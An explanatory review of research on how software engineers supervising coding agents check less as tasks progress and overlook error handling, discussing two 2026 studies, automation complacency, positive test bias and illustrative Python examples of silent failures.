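# Declining engagement among software engineers using coding agents, and the neglect of error handling

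## Coding agents, happy paths and error handling

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done, while a software engineer supervises. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) reports that four engineers using coding agents put most of their effort into planning and little into checking the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers left 43 of 71 silent defects (errors in code that runs and passes the available checks) unresolved, often while confident that the code was right. The main worry is error-handling code, which runs only when something goes wrong, so an engineer who checks only that the expected result appears never sees it run.

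Developers have adopted AI agents quickly. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using them (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did.

### How a coding agent works through a task

Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly did code completion. As the engineer types, the tool proposes the next line or block, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects it. Every suggestion appears where the engineer is already working. Agents instead take on a whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish the two kinds of tool.

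*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. When the engineer types a request, a program combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to a language model. The model returns either a message for the engineer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop can continue for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message instead and control goes back to the engineer.

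In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the cycle ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The engineer then receives a short summary, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Reading the code itself is a separate step that the engineer can skip.

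Many agents also offer a plan mode, where the agent explores the project and proposes an approach without editing any source files. The engineer corrects the plan, then lets the agent proceed. However, *Waypoint* (2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which good plans improved results, poor plans led to worse results than no plan, and agents frequently deviated from the plans in their instructions. Careful attention to the plan therefore can't fully replace attention to the code.

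### What the engineer still decides

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) roughly measures who makes which decisions, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and the agent produced some 2,400 words of output per turn.

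The exact percentages deserve some caution because they come from the company that sells the agent, which used a model to read the transcripts. The split still matters here because how a program should react when an operation fails will often count as a detail of execution, which the agent decides unless the engineer raises it in the plan.

Engineers can also interrupt an agent midway, and they may have to approve individual actions. Wu and colleagues treat this approval as separate from reading the code, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. How often engineers are asked for approval depends on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. In its auto mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks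 the risky ones without asking.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, use the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. They surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 82% reported spending less time writing code.

### Tests, pull requests and code review

Software teams check agents' work with methods they used long before agents arrived, such as automated tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Teams collect hundreds or thousands of tests and run them automatically after each change. A passing run shows that the software behaved correctly on the inputs somebody thought to include, but it gives no direct evidence about other inputs.

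A pull request is a set of code changes that an author submits for review before merging it into the project. In code review, other engineers read the changes, ask questions, request corrections, and approve or reject the pull request. For much agent-written code, this review is the main time anyone other than the person who prompted the agent looks at the result.

Code review was already hard before coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite Bacchelli and Bird, who found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. They also cite Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers had the same trouble with unfamiliar agent-written code and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Some people would drop human review altogether. *The End of Code Review* (2026) is subtitled "Coding Agents Supersede Human Inspection".

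### Happy path, failure path and error handling

Suppose a program has to save a customer's record in a database and tell the user how it went. A careless version in Python could look like this:

```python
def save_customer(record):
    try:
        database.insert(record)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "Saved"
```

The happy path is the sequence of steps a program follows when inputs are as expected and nothing fails. Here, the program stores the record in the database and the user sees "Saved". The failure path is what the program does when an input is unusual or an operation fails. If the database is unreachable, the insert raises an exception (Python's signal of an error) and the program jumps to the lines under `except`. Those lines are the error handling, the code that detects a failure and then reports it, recovers from it or stops. Here they do nothing, so the user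 still sees "Saved" even though the record was not stored.

The function works when the database is working. But the empty handler hides any failure, which makes the function worse than a version with no error handling. Without the `try`, the exception would have stopped the program with an error message, and somebody would have noticed.

It also isn't obvious what the handler should do. The program could try again, but if the database had stored the record and only its reply was lost, a second attempt might store the record twice. The program could also ask the user to come back later, keep the record in a local queue, or shut down. The right choice depends on how much the record matters and who is waiting for it, and an agent may not be able to tell that from the code.

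### What mishandled errors do to large systems

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) give strong evidence that failure paths matter. They studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 failures from the projects' records of severe faults since 2010 and traced each one through the logs, the source code and the eventual fix. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

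In 44 of those 48 cases (92%), the software detected a problem, such as a hardware fault or a bad configuration, and signalled an error that it could have survived. The code for handling that error then did the wrong thing, and the whole system went down or lost data. Among the 150 milder failures, only 25% involved incorrect error handling.

| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of catastrophic failures |
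|---|---|
| It ignored the error, or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
| It caught too broad a class of errors and shut everything down | 8% |
| It contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" note | 2% |
| The mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the handler would have exposed it | 23% |
| The mistake was complex, and developers had not foreseen the situation | 34% |

The first four rows add up to 58%, and these are the failures that the "simple testing" in the paper's title could have prevented. One of them, in HBase, looks a lot like the customer record above. The system was splitting a table that had grown too large, and a flaky file system made the split fail after the old table's entry was gone. The handler only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. The fix was to retry. In MapReduce, a developer had left a "TODO" in a handler. Jobs hung as a result, and one user reported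 having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill them.

In all but one case, the developers' code checked for the error. They had written a handler but often hadn't tested it properly, so a reviewer learns little from seeing that a handler exists.

The 92% is the share of catastrophes that involved bad error handling. It doesn't measure how much error handling is bad, and Yuan and colleagues concede that their method missed the many errors that the software handled properly. HBase alone supplied 21 of the 48 cases, and the results might well differ for a phone app or a payroll script. Still, people were neglecting failure paths years before coding agents existed, even in mature projects that already used bug-finding tools and deliberately injected errors during testing.

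### Automation complacency

Research on human behaviour offers two explanations for this neglect, both of which also predate coding agents. One is automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less when it has usually worked.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where machines had taken over routine control and people were left to watch and step in when needed. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and that operators will not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The job itself is also odd, because designers install the automatic system to do the work better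 than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

Not all of this applies to software. An engineer can come back to code later, so the half-hour limit probably matters little for code review. The effect of long success seems more relevant, as does Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Bainbridge worried about controllers that compensated for a fault so well that nobody saw the trend until it was out of control. An empty exception handler hides errors in much the same way.

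*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. An engineer who answers messages while an agent runs is in a similar situation. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

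Checking less isn't always a mistake. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. If an agent is usually right and its errors are easy to fix, an engineer may be right to skim its output. The case for close reading is stronger when errors are serious and hard to notice, as mishandled failures often are.

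### Positive test bias

The other explanation, which doesn't depend on automation, is positive test bias, the tendency of software testers to try inputs that should work. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) found that testers ran about four times as many tests designed to show that the program works as tests designed to challenge it. In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), people tended to test only the behavior listed in the program's written specification. For example, if the specification reads "save the customer's record", most people would test saving a record but wouldn't think to disconnect the database first.

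Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, checked whether the bias depended on the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification or the presence of errors in the program. It appeared in every condition, though expertise and fuller specifications reduced it somewhat. Testers who talked aloud as they worked seemed to draw their hypotheses from the specification. The four-to-one ratio doesn't by itself prove that the testing was bad, since a program first has to do its job, but it suggests that the untested code will mostly be error handling.

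With a coding agent, the engineer's request and the approved plan serve as the specification. Experiments from the 1990s can't establish whether the finding carries over to this setting. If it does, an engineer who never mentions database outages in the plan is also unlikely to test for them afterwards, and writing failure cases into the plan should help.

If complacency explains the neglect, engineers would check failure paths less after an agent has served them well than they would in code they wrote themselves, whereas if positive test bias explains it, they would neglect failure paths either way. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare engineers who use agents with engineers who work without one, or with the same engineers before they came to rely on one. Observing only people who use agents can show that they skip failure paths, but not that the agent is the reason.

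## Four engineers and an Excel script

Catalan and colleagues wrote up their study in March 2026 for a workshop on "tools for thought" at CHI, a large human-computer interaction conference. They call it formative, which in design research means a small early study that looks for problems before anyone builds a solution. Three of the four authors work at Samsung R&D Institute Philippines. The claim that engineers who use coding agents recall, understand, analyse and evaluate only the happy path comes from this study.

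### The agent and the task

The four participants came from one company and differed in professional experience: under a year (P1), one to five years (P2), six to ten years (P3) and more than ten (P4). All four used Cline, an open-source coding agent with the usual Plan mode and an Act mode for carrying out the plan. According to Cline's documentation, the agent can still draw on the planning conversation in Act mode.

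Every participant received the same prompt, with a blank for their choice of programming language. It asked for a script that checks all the Excel files in a folder and finds the one with a "dashboard" sheet. In that sheet, the script should copy the values "from column C to E". It should then create a new workbook with all the data from the current one, and name the new sheet after the current workbook.

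The prompt came from *DevGPT*, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Between July and October 2023, Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2023) collected links to conversations that people had shared on GitHub and Hacker News, a forum for programmers. So somebody once wanted this script, or something close to it, which makes the task more natural than a programming puzzle. But that person was asking a chatbot, and the dataset includes only conversations that people chose to share, so it isn't a sample of what engineers now give to agents. The four participants also had no use for the script themselves.

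Each session started in Plan mode. Once satisfied with the plan, the participant switched to Act mode, and Cline wrote the code, ran it and checked the result against the requirements. The session ended when Cline showed "Start New Task". A moderator took notes throughout. Participants then answered a ten-question survey from memory, because they couldn't go back to the editor.

### Bloom's taxonomy and cognitive load

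The survey is based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of teaching goals published in 1956 by a committee of educators led by Benjamin Bloom. A 2001 revision has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Catalan and colleagues treat the lower levels as the foundation for the higher ones. On this view, an engineer who can't remember or understand what the agent did would struggle to analyse or evaluate it. They left out "apply" and "create" because they thought those levels needed evidence from several interactions, and each participant had only one.

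How much a failure at a low level matters depends on how strict the hierarchy is. Krathwohl (2002) explains in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* that the original version assumed a cumulative order, in which people have to master the simpler categories before the more complex ones. A short guide by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2019) describes the revised order as rough, with some overlap. The looser reading seems right for software. An engineer who doesn't remember any of the code can still evaluate one failure path by renaming the dashboard sheet, running the script again and seeing what happens.

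The paper also draws on cognitive load theory, which distinguishes three kinds of load on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material. Extraneous load comes from the way it is presented, such as a cluttered page. Germane load is the effort of building an understanding of it. Because all three share the same limited capacity, a bad presentation can leave too little for understanding.

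In the Excel task, working out what the prompt means would be mostly intrinsic load, and keeping up with an agent's output as it scrolls past would be mostly extraneous load. Working out what the script does with a file it can't open would be germane load, which is the part that matters for error handling. The survey doesn't measure load, so the study doesn't test the theory, but the theory helps to interpret what the moderator saw.

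### What the engineers did

Catalan and colleagues divided the sessions into planning, execution and evaluation to present their findings. During planning, participants read the prompt, waited for Cline's plan and judged it. They put the most mental effort into this phase because, according to the paper, they had to make sure the agent understood the requirements before it started.

Planning would take effort here anyway, because the participants were reading somebody else's ambiguous request for the first time. "From column C to E" could mean copying column C into column E, or copying columns C, D and E. "All the data" could mean the dashboard sheet or every sheet. An engineer who had come up with the task would already have known which was meant and might have planned less.

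Cline also encourages this division of effort. Plan mode is the default, and Cline's *Plan Smarter, Code Faster* urges users to give the agent as much context as possible at the start, promising that the briefing will be worth the time "many times over". A participant who worked hard on the plan and then let the agent run was using the tool as its maker recommends. The pattern may therefore be due as much to Cline as to the engineers, and an agent without a separate planning mode might produce a different one.

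Participants engaged minimally during execution. Cline produced text in real time as it wrote and ran the code, and when it finished a step, participants quickly told it to continue. P4 remarked, "I'm not reading all of that", which gave the paper its title. Catalan and colleagues suggest that there was too much text to take in.

People who look away while an agent works may plan to read the code later. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, ran an eye-tracking experiment with 53 people who knew some Java and interviewed them about the AI tools they normally used. About 60% said they waited for the code to finish appearing before they read it. Several found the output too fast to follow, and some switched to another tab while they waited. Most of these participants were in their early twenties, and the interviews concerned generated code in general, not long agent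 sessions. Still, it is sensible to wait until code has stopped changing before reading it.

Postponement doesn't explain the engineers' behavior in the evaluation phase of the Excel sessions, though. They could now look at the finished code, the Excel files and Cline's own assessment. The Excel files were correct, and the engineers paid little attention to how Cline had produced them, including the source code.

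P4 was an exception at one point, engaging with the task again when the output was wrong. This happened once, in one session, but it is evidence against the idea that the engineers had run out of attention or stopped caring, since P4 still had attention to give when a failure was visible. It also fits poorly with the abstract's statement that engagement "consistently declines as tasks progress". The episode doesn't show what P4 would have done about an error in code that never ran during the session, because such an error wouldn't have produced a wrong workbook to react to.

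### What they remembered and why they stopped

The survey started with three factual questions, and Catalan and colleagues checked the answers against each participant's working folder. It ended by asking why participants had or hadn't adjusted the code further.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional experience | Under 1 year | 1–5 years | 6–10 years | Over 10 years |
| Name of the working folder | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
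| Name of the first file created | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Number of functions in the script | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Reason given at the end | "It generated my desired output" | "I trust Cline" | "It worked" | The code was "well-documented and readable enough" |

The two less experienced engineers got four of their six answers right, and the two more experienced ones got one of six. There was only one person per experience band, which is too few to draw any conclusion from the difference.

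None of the four engineers knew how many functions the script had. But nobody had told them to count, and plenty of programmers couldn't say how many functions they wrote themselves an hour ago. The folder's name isn't a fact about the code. Wrong answers about such incidental details show that the participants didn't remember them, not that they didn't understand the script.

The questions about understanding are more relevant, but they relied on self-ratings. Half of the participants agreed that they could reliably give a concise summary of the first function. Half also felt able to analyse the code and were confident about edge cases. Nobody had to write the summary or trace the order in which the functions run, so a careful reader and an overconfident one would have the same ratings.

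Only one question, whether the script could handle a folder with no Excel files, described a failure path. The engineers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". "Handle" is ambiguous. A script that finds no files and exits without a message hasn't crashed, so one engineer could reasonably answer "yes" and another "no" about the same code.

The survey's highest level, "Evaluate", depended on whether participants had adjusted the script by hand, so an engineer who read every line and found nothing to fix would give the same answer as one who never opened the file. The reasons in the last row of the table are more useful. P1 and P3 judged the script by its output. P2 trusted the agent, which is closer to automation complacency. P4 had refused to read "all of that" but mentioned the code's documentation and readability, and so had apparently read some of it or at least formed an impression.

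A survey at the end also can't show a decline, because that would require the same measure during or after each phase. Most of the questions were about things that didn't exist until the agent had started writing, and nobody tested whether participants remembered the plan any better. The claim that engagement fell therefore rests on the moderator's observations. An observer can reasonably notice that somebody is clicking "proceed" without reading, but can less easily tell how hard a silent person is thinking about a plan.

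In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured students' engagement while they worked. They built a code completion tool that logs how students treat each suggestion and gives them attention checks. Students who accepted suggestions at a higher rate did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. These are correlations among students using code completion, so they don't transfer directly to professionals using agents. But similar checks after the plan, during execution and at the end would have let Catalan and colleagues track engagement across the task instead of measuring it once.

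Catalan and colleagues are considering eye tracking for later work. It would be useful for showing where engineers look, but results from Su and colleagues suggest some caution about inferring more than that. They compared code that appeared character by character with code that appeared in meaningful chunks. People looked at each spot for longer when the code appeared in chunks, but average comprehension scores were almost identical, at 4.93 and 5.00.

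### Greedy allocation of effort

Catalan and colleagues explain the sessions as a greedy allocation of effort. A greedy algorithm takes whatever option looks best at each step without considering how it will affect later steps. In this account, the engineers put their effort where it most directly helped them get the right output. A misunderstood requirement would spoil the Excel file, so they gave the plan close attention. Opening the finished file showed at once whether the script had worked, so they checked that too, but reading the code wouldn't have improved a file that was already correct.

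The paper also uses a different explanation, that the text was too much to take in. If overload is the problem, a shorter and clearer presentation should lead engineers to look at the failure paths. If effort follows the output, they would skip even a very clear account of the error handling as long as the Excel file looked right. P4's remark about not reading everything fits overload, while P4's return to the task after a wrong output fits greedy allocation, as do the answers from P1 and P3. Four sessions with one style of output are not enough to tell how much each contributed. The difference matters for the paper's design proposals, which include both richer presentation and devices that force engineers to think.

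Greedy allocation also overlaps with positive test bias, since the request doesn't mention failure. It refers to "the one" file with a dashboard sheet, which implies there will always be exactly one.

### What a correct Excel file can hide

The example below illustrates how a short program could satisfy the request and produce a good-looking workbook, but still fail to handle common problems. It isn't one of the scripts from the study, and its problems aren't findings about those scripts. It uses Python and openpyxl, a library for reading and writing Excel files. It copies column C into column E, which is one reading of "from column C to E", and it copies only the dashboard sheet.

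```python
from pathlib import Path
from openpyxl import Workbook, load_workbook

for path in Path(".").glob("*.xlsx"):
    book = load_workbook(path)
    if "dashboard" in book.sheetnames:
        source = book["dashboard"]
        for row in range(1, source.max_row + 1):
            source.cell(row, 5).value = source.cell(row, 3).value
        new_book = Workbook()
        target = new_book.active
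        target.title = path.stem
        for values in source.values:
            target.append(values)
        new_book.save("output.xlsx")
```

Put one suitable workbook in a folder, run the script, and `output.xlsx` appears with the right data and the right sheet name. An engineer who opens it has good evidence that the happy path works. That evidence doesn't cover any of these cases:

| Situation | What this script does | What it should do |
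|---|---|---|
| No workbook has a dashboard sheet | Ends without a message or a new file | Say that it found no match, list the files it checked and exit with an error code |
| Two workbooks have one | Saves both results under the same name, so only the later one survives | Name both files and stop, because the request assumes a single match |
| A workbook is corrupt or locked | Stops with a Python error when it fails to open that file | Name the file, check the others and warn that the search is incomplete |
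| The workbook's name isn't a valid sheet name | Stops if the name contains a character such as "[", but only warns if it has more than 31 characters | Replace or shorten the name and tell the user what it chose |
| `output.xlsx` already exists | Replaces it | Keep the old file and ask, or save under a new name |

These are all ordinary cases. The search is case-sensitive, so it doesn't match a sheet called "Dashboard". While a workbook is open in Excel on Windows, Excel keeps a temporary file beside it whose name starts with "~$" and ends in ".xlsx". The script will try to open that file too, and fail. For the last row, openpyxl's *Tutorial* warns that saving a workbook "will overwrite existing files without warning".

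Silent failures are worse in combination. Suppose the script worked last week, and a colleague has since renamed the dashboard sheet. The engineer runs the script again and it finds nothing, but last week's `output.xlsx` is still in the folder. The file opens normally and looks right, so an engineer who checks it will wrongly conclude that the new run worked.

A corrupt file at least stops this version with an error. An agent might try to make the script more robust by wrapping the loading step in a `try` and skipping any file that raises an exception. If the skipped file is the one with the dashboard sheet, the script would no longer report the failure. The empty handler in the customer-record example makes the same mistake. Somebody skimming the code would still think it was more carefully written than the version without the `try`.

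As with the customer record, the right response depends on what the output is for. If the script finds one match and one unreadable file, it could reasonably continue with a warning, or stop because the unreadable file might also contain a dashboard sheet. A warning is probably enough for a personal folder, but stopping seems better for monthly accounts. Cline advises using Plan mode to "explore edge cases before implementation".

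A quick look at the output can miss other problems besides poor error handling. By default, openpyxl reads a cell's formula, not the value Excel last calculated for it. If column C draws on another sheet, the new workbook will contain formulas that refer to a sheet it doesn't have. An engineer who tested the script on plain numbers wouldn't see this.

### Was it wrong not to read the code?

Checking the failure paths may not be worth the time for a script that runs once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the check takes 15 minutes and that skipping it carries a one-in-five chance of a problem that takes 20 minutes to fix. Skipping the check then loses 4 minutes on average, so the engineer should skip it. Now suppose that the same script runs every night and sends its result to the finance department. The 15-minute check is then worth doing, because some of these failures become very likely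 over a year and a wrong figure could take days to trace.

Even for a one-off script, it's worth briefly considering damage that can't be undone, such as overwriting the only copy of a file, which takes one line of code to prevent.

The Excel task looks much more like the one-off case. On it, an engineer who sensibly saved effort and one who neglected a duty would have behaved in much the same way. Catalan and colleagues seem to recognise this difficulty, because they plan to add a more open-ended task that would "reward cognitive engagement". The study's poster calls the missed details "potentially critical", which assumes a setting in which they would matter.

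### How much four sessions can support

The study's four cases are enough to provide decent evidence that professional engineers can complete a task with an agent, be satisfied with the result and remember little of the code. None of the four knew how many functions they had just accepted, and the reasons they gave show that engineers can stop checking because the output works or simply because they trust the agent.

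Four engineers are too few to show how often this happens. Even if they had been a random sample of all engineers, the finding that none of them could give the number of functions would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 60% of engineers being able to do so. The finding that two of the four understood the first function would be compatible with a true share between 7% and 93%. They also weren't a random sample, since they all worked for the same employer.

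The study also had no group that worked without an agent, and people's attention may fall over the course of any task. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark each did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. The researchers varied the order and recorded brain activity, eye movements and, for the Italian students, heart rate and skin conductance.

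The ratio of theta to alpha brain waves tends to rise with mental effort. It was 1.11 units lower when students had ChatGPT, but it was also 1.03 units lower in the second task than in the first. So the ratio differed about as much between the first and second tasks as it did with and without AI.

Burelli and colleagues found small effects. AI use and task order together explained about 2% of the variation in the ratio, and none of the other nine measures differed between the conditions across the whole experiment. In the second task alone, the brain measure no longer differed, though students blinked more with AI, which the researchers also interpret as lower effort. The students used a chatbot in a split screen, and an agent that does the whole task might well reduce effort more. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that AI lowers engagement, and it also shows why the Excel sessions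 needed a comparison.

The largest gap is that Catalan and colleagues didn't test whether the four scripts handled failures properly, and they planted no defect for the engineers to find. Cline may have written sensible checks for a missing sheet and an existing file, in which case the engineers lost nothing by not reading them, or it may have written none. Running each script on a folder with no dashboard sheet would have partly answered this in a few minutes.

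## Thirty-six programmers and defects that pass the checks

Unlike Catalan and colleagues, Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects for people to find. They put a silent defect into a third of the tasks they gave to 36 programmers, then recorded what each programmer did about it. Before designing the experiment, they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without much checking.

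### Twelve interviews about not checking

The interviewees were four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. In each half-hour conversation, the interviewer described people who carry on with a task while "doing relatively little checking", asked whether that sounded familiar, and asked for an example. Most people would come up with an example after a prompt like that, so the interviews can't show how common the behavior is, though the reasons people gave are more useful.

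Interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, when the task bored them, or when they trusted the AI. One professional wouldn't use AI output directly in high-value work but readily accepted it elsewhere. Another examined the system's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This closely matches the standard description of automation complacency, except that the speaker seems to have decided to stop checking instead of drifting into it.

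Others said they could lapse without noticing. One student said they might not realise it when busy. Another noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". But a third knew it was happening and called it a discipline problem. An observer would have trouble telling who had noticed and who hadn't.

Interacting a lot with the agent wasn't a reliable sign of checking its work either. A long exchange could consist of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had just broken. A short prompt could be lazy or efficient. Several interviewees judged only the visible result, and one watched YouTube while Codex worked. Based on the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming for the experiment because they could establish objectively whether the code was right. They also decided to compare obvious failures with hidden ones.

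### The experiment

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old. In Python, 6 rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions that could belong to a gym's booking system. The screen showed a task brief, a code editor, a panel for running the code on inputs the participant chose, and the agent, which edited the file directly.

Each function had to pass a set of hidden "pre-merge checks" before participants could submit it. According to the participants' instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the function met every requirement or handled every edge case correctly.

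The agent's first version of each function fell into one of three conditions:

- correct code, which passed the checks
- a silent defect, where the code was wrong but still passed
- a visible failure, where the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem

Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, working under each condition once per round, in the same order both times. That order and the assignment of tasks varied between participants. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done.

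Participants readily dealt with the visible failures. A comment named the problem, and they couldn't hand the function over until it passed, so their success in that condition is weak evidence of how closely they were paying attention.

The silent defects were much harder to catch, and some were far harder than others. One participant recorded no activity on the last task, which leaves 71 silent-defect tasks.

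| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing: total each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Tags: merge duplicate class tags, ignoring capitals | Treats capitals as different again in the final sort | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist: give each member one place in a queue | Keeps the request listed first, not the one made first | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
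| Equipment: report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Two readings for one machine, with the newer one second | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance: list who came to each class | Drops members from every class after their first | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Conflicts: merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that only touch | Two back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |

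None of these defects is in error handling in the strict sense, because none involves a failure such as a missing file or a database outage. Some involve slightly unusual inputs, such as records out of order, but another involves an ordinary one, a member who attends two classes. The experiment therefore measures how well people find errors that the available checks miss. Checks often miss bad error handling too, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

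### Perceived, behavioral and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "oversight". One, perceived oversight, is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

Behavioral oversight is what people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, returning to the brief, running the function on their own inputs, writing tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight means finding and fixing the defect.

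The distinction matters because a company can easily log that an engineer opened the file, ran the tests and approved the change, and still not know whether the engineer would have caught a mistake. Effective oversight is a harsh measure, though, because a programmer who tried five sensible inputs and missed the defect gets the same score as one who tried none.

### Where the checking stopped

To find out where participants went wrong, the researchers categorized the messages participants sent to the agent and the test code they wrote. They combined these with the activity logs and followed each of the 71 tasks through a series of stages.

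| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without going through all these stages, for a total of 28. In 6 of the other 43, they relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they did extra checking but never aimed it at anything specific. In 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another 5, they misread revealing evidence, and in 4 they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

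In 29 of the 43 misses, about two thirds, nobody examined a particular requirement that the code might have violated. Only six of those 29 involved no extra checking, so telling people to check more would address a small part of the problem.

Distinguishing generic from task-specific checking requires judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material, and the two researchers agreed 75% of the time. The middle rows of the table are therefore less certain than the first and last.

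Generic checking included rerunning the example from the brief and asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Positive test bias would predict that programmers rerun the example. Recent agents aren't very good at finding their own mistakes, so asking them to check is less useful than it sounds.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks. They identified the first complete solution in each run, graded it in a fresh environment and compared the grade with the agent's own verdict. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. An agent's verdict was right 93% of the time when it reported an error, but only 52% of the time when it found none.

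The last figure is so low partly because the tasks were hard and wrong solutions were common. The agents gave a clean verdict to 90% of correct solutions and about 39% of wrong ones, so a clean verdict multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by roughly 2.3. In the programming experiment, half of the functions that passed the checks on arrival were wrong. A clean verdict from a self-check this accurate would raise the probability that such a function was right from 50% to about 70%, which is useful but not enough to justify stopping there.

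Asking the agent to write tests, as one participant did, has the same weakness if nobody checks what the tests cover. Another participant relied on the available test cases and the required checks, "and when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". A more careful participant found a defect because they had noticed that the example for the tags task didn't include any mixed-case duplicates: "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed."

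### Why one billing test works and another doesn't

The billing task shows how a reasonable test can miss a defect. The function has to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The code below is an illustration with the same defect as the study's version:

```python
def member_totals(charges):
    totals = {}
    for member, amount, status in charges:
        if status in ("cancelled", "refunded"):
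            continue
        totals[member] = totals.get(member, 0) + amount
    return totals
```

The `continue` line skips a charge, which is right if the gym cancelled it. A refund should instead reduce the total. Suppose a programmer tries three tests for one member:

| Charges | Correct total | This function's total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
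| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

The second test is a good one. It comes from the requirements, and a different mistake, such as adding cancelled charges, would have made it fail. Its two charges together run every line of the function, including the defective one, so a tool that measures how much of the code the tests have run would report 100%. But the defective line gives the right result for cancelled charges, so the test passes.

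According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the code puts the program into a wrong state, and that state affects the output. A later version of the model adds a fourth condition, that the test must compare the output with the right expectation. The cancelled charge meets only the first condition. The refund meets the first three, but to meet the fourth, the programmer has to know that the answer should be zero.

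Somebody who enters a charge and a refund and sees "$50" has the evidence but learns nothing from it without working out the expected total. In five of the misses in the experiment, the participant had the evidence and misread it.

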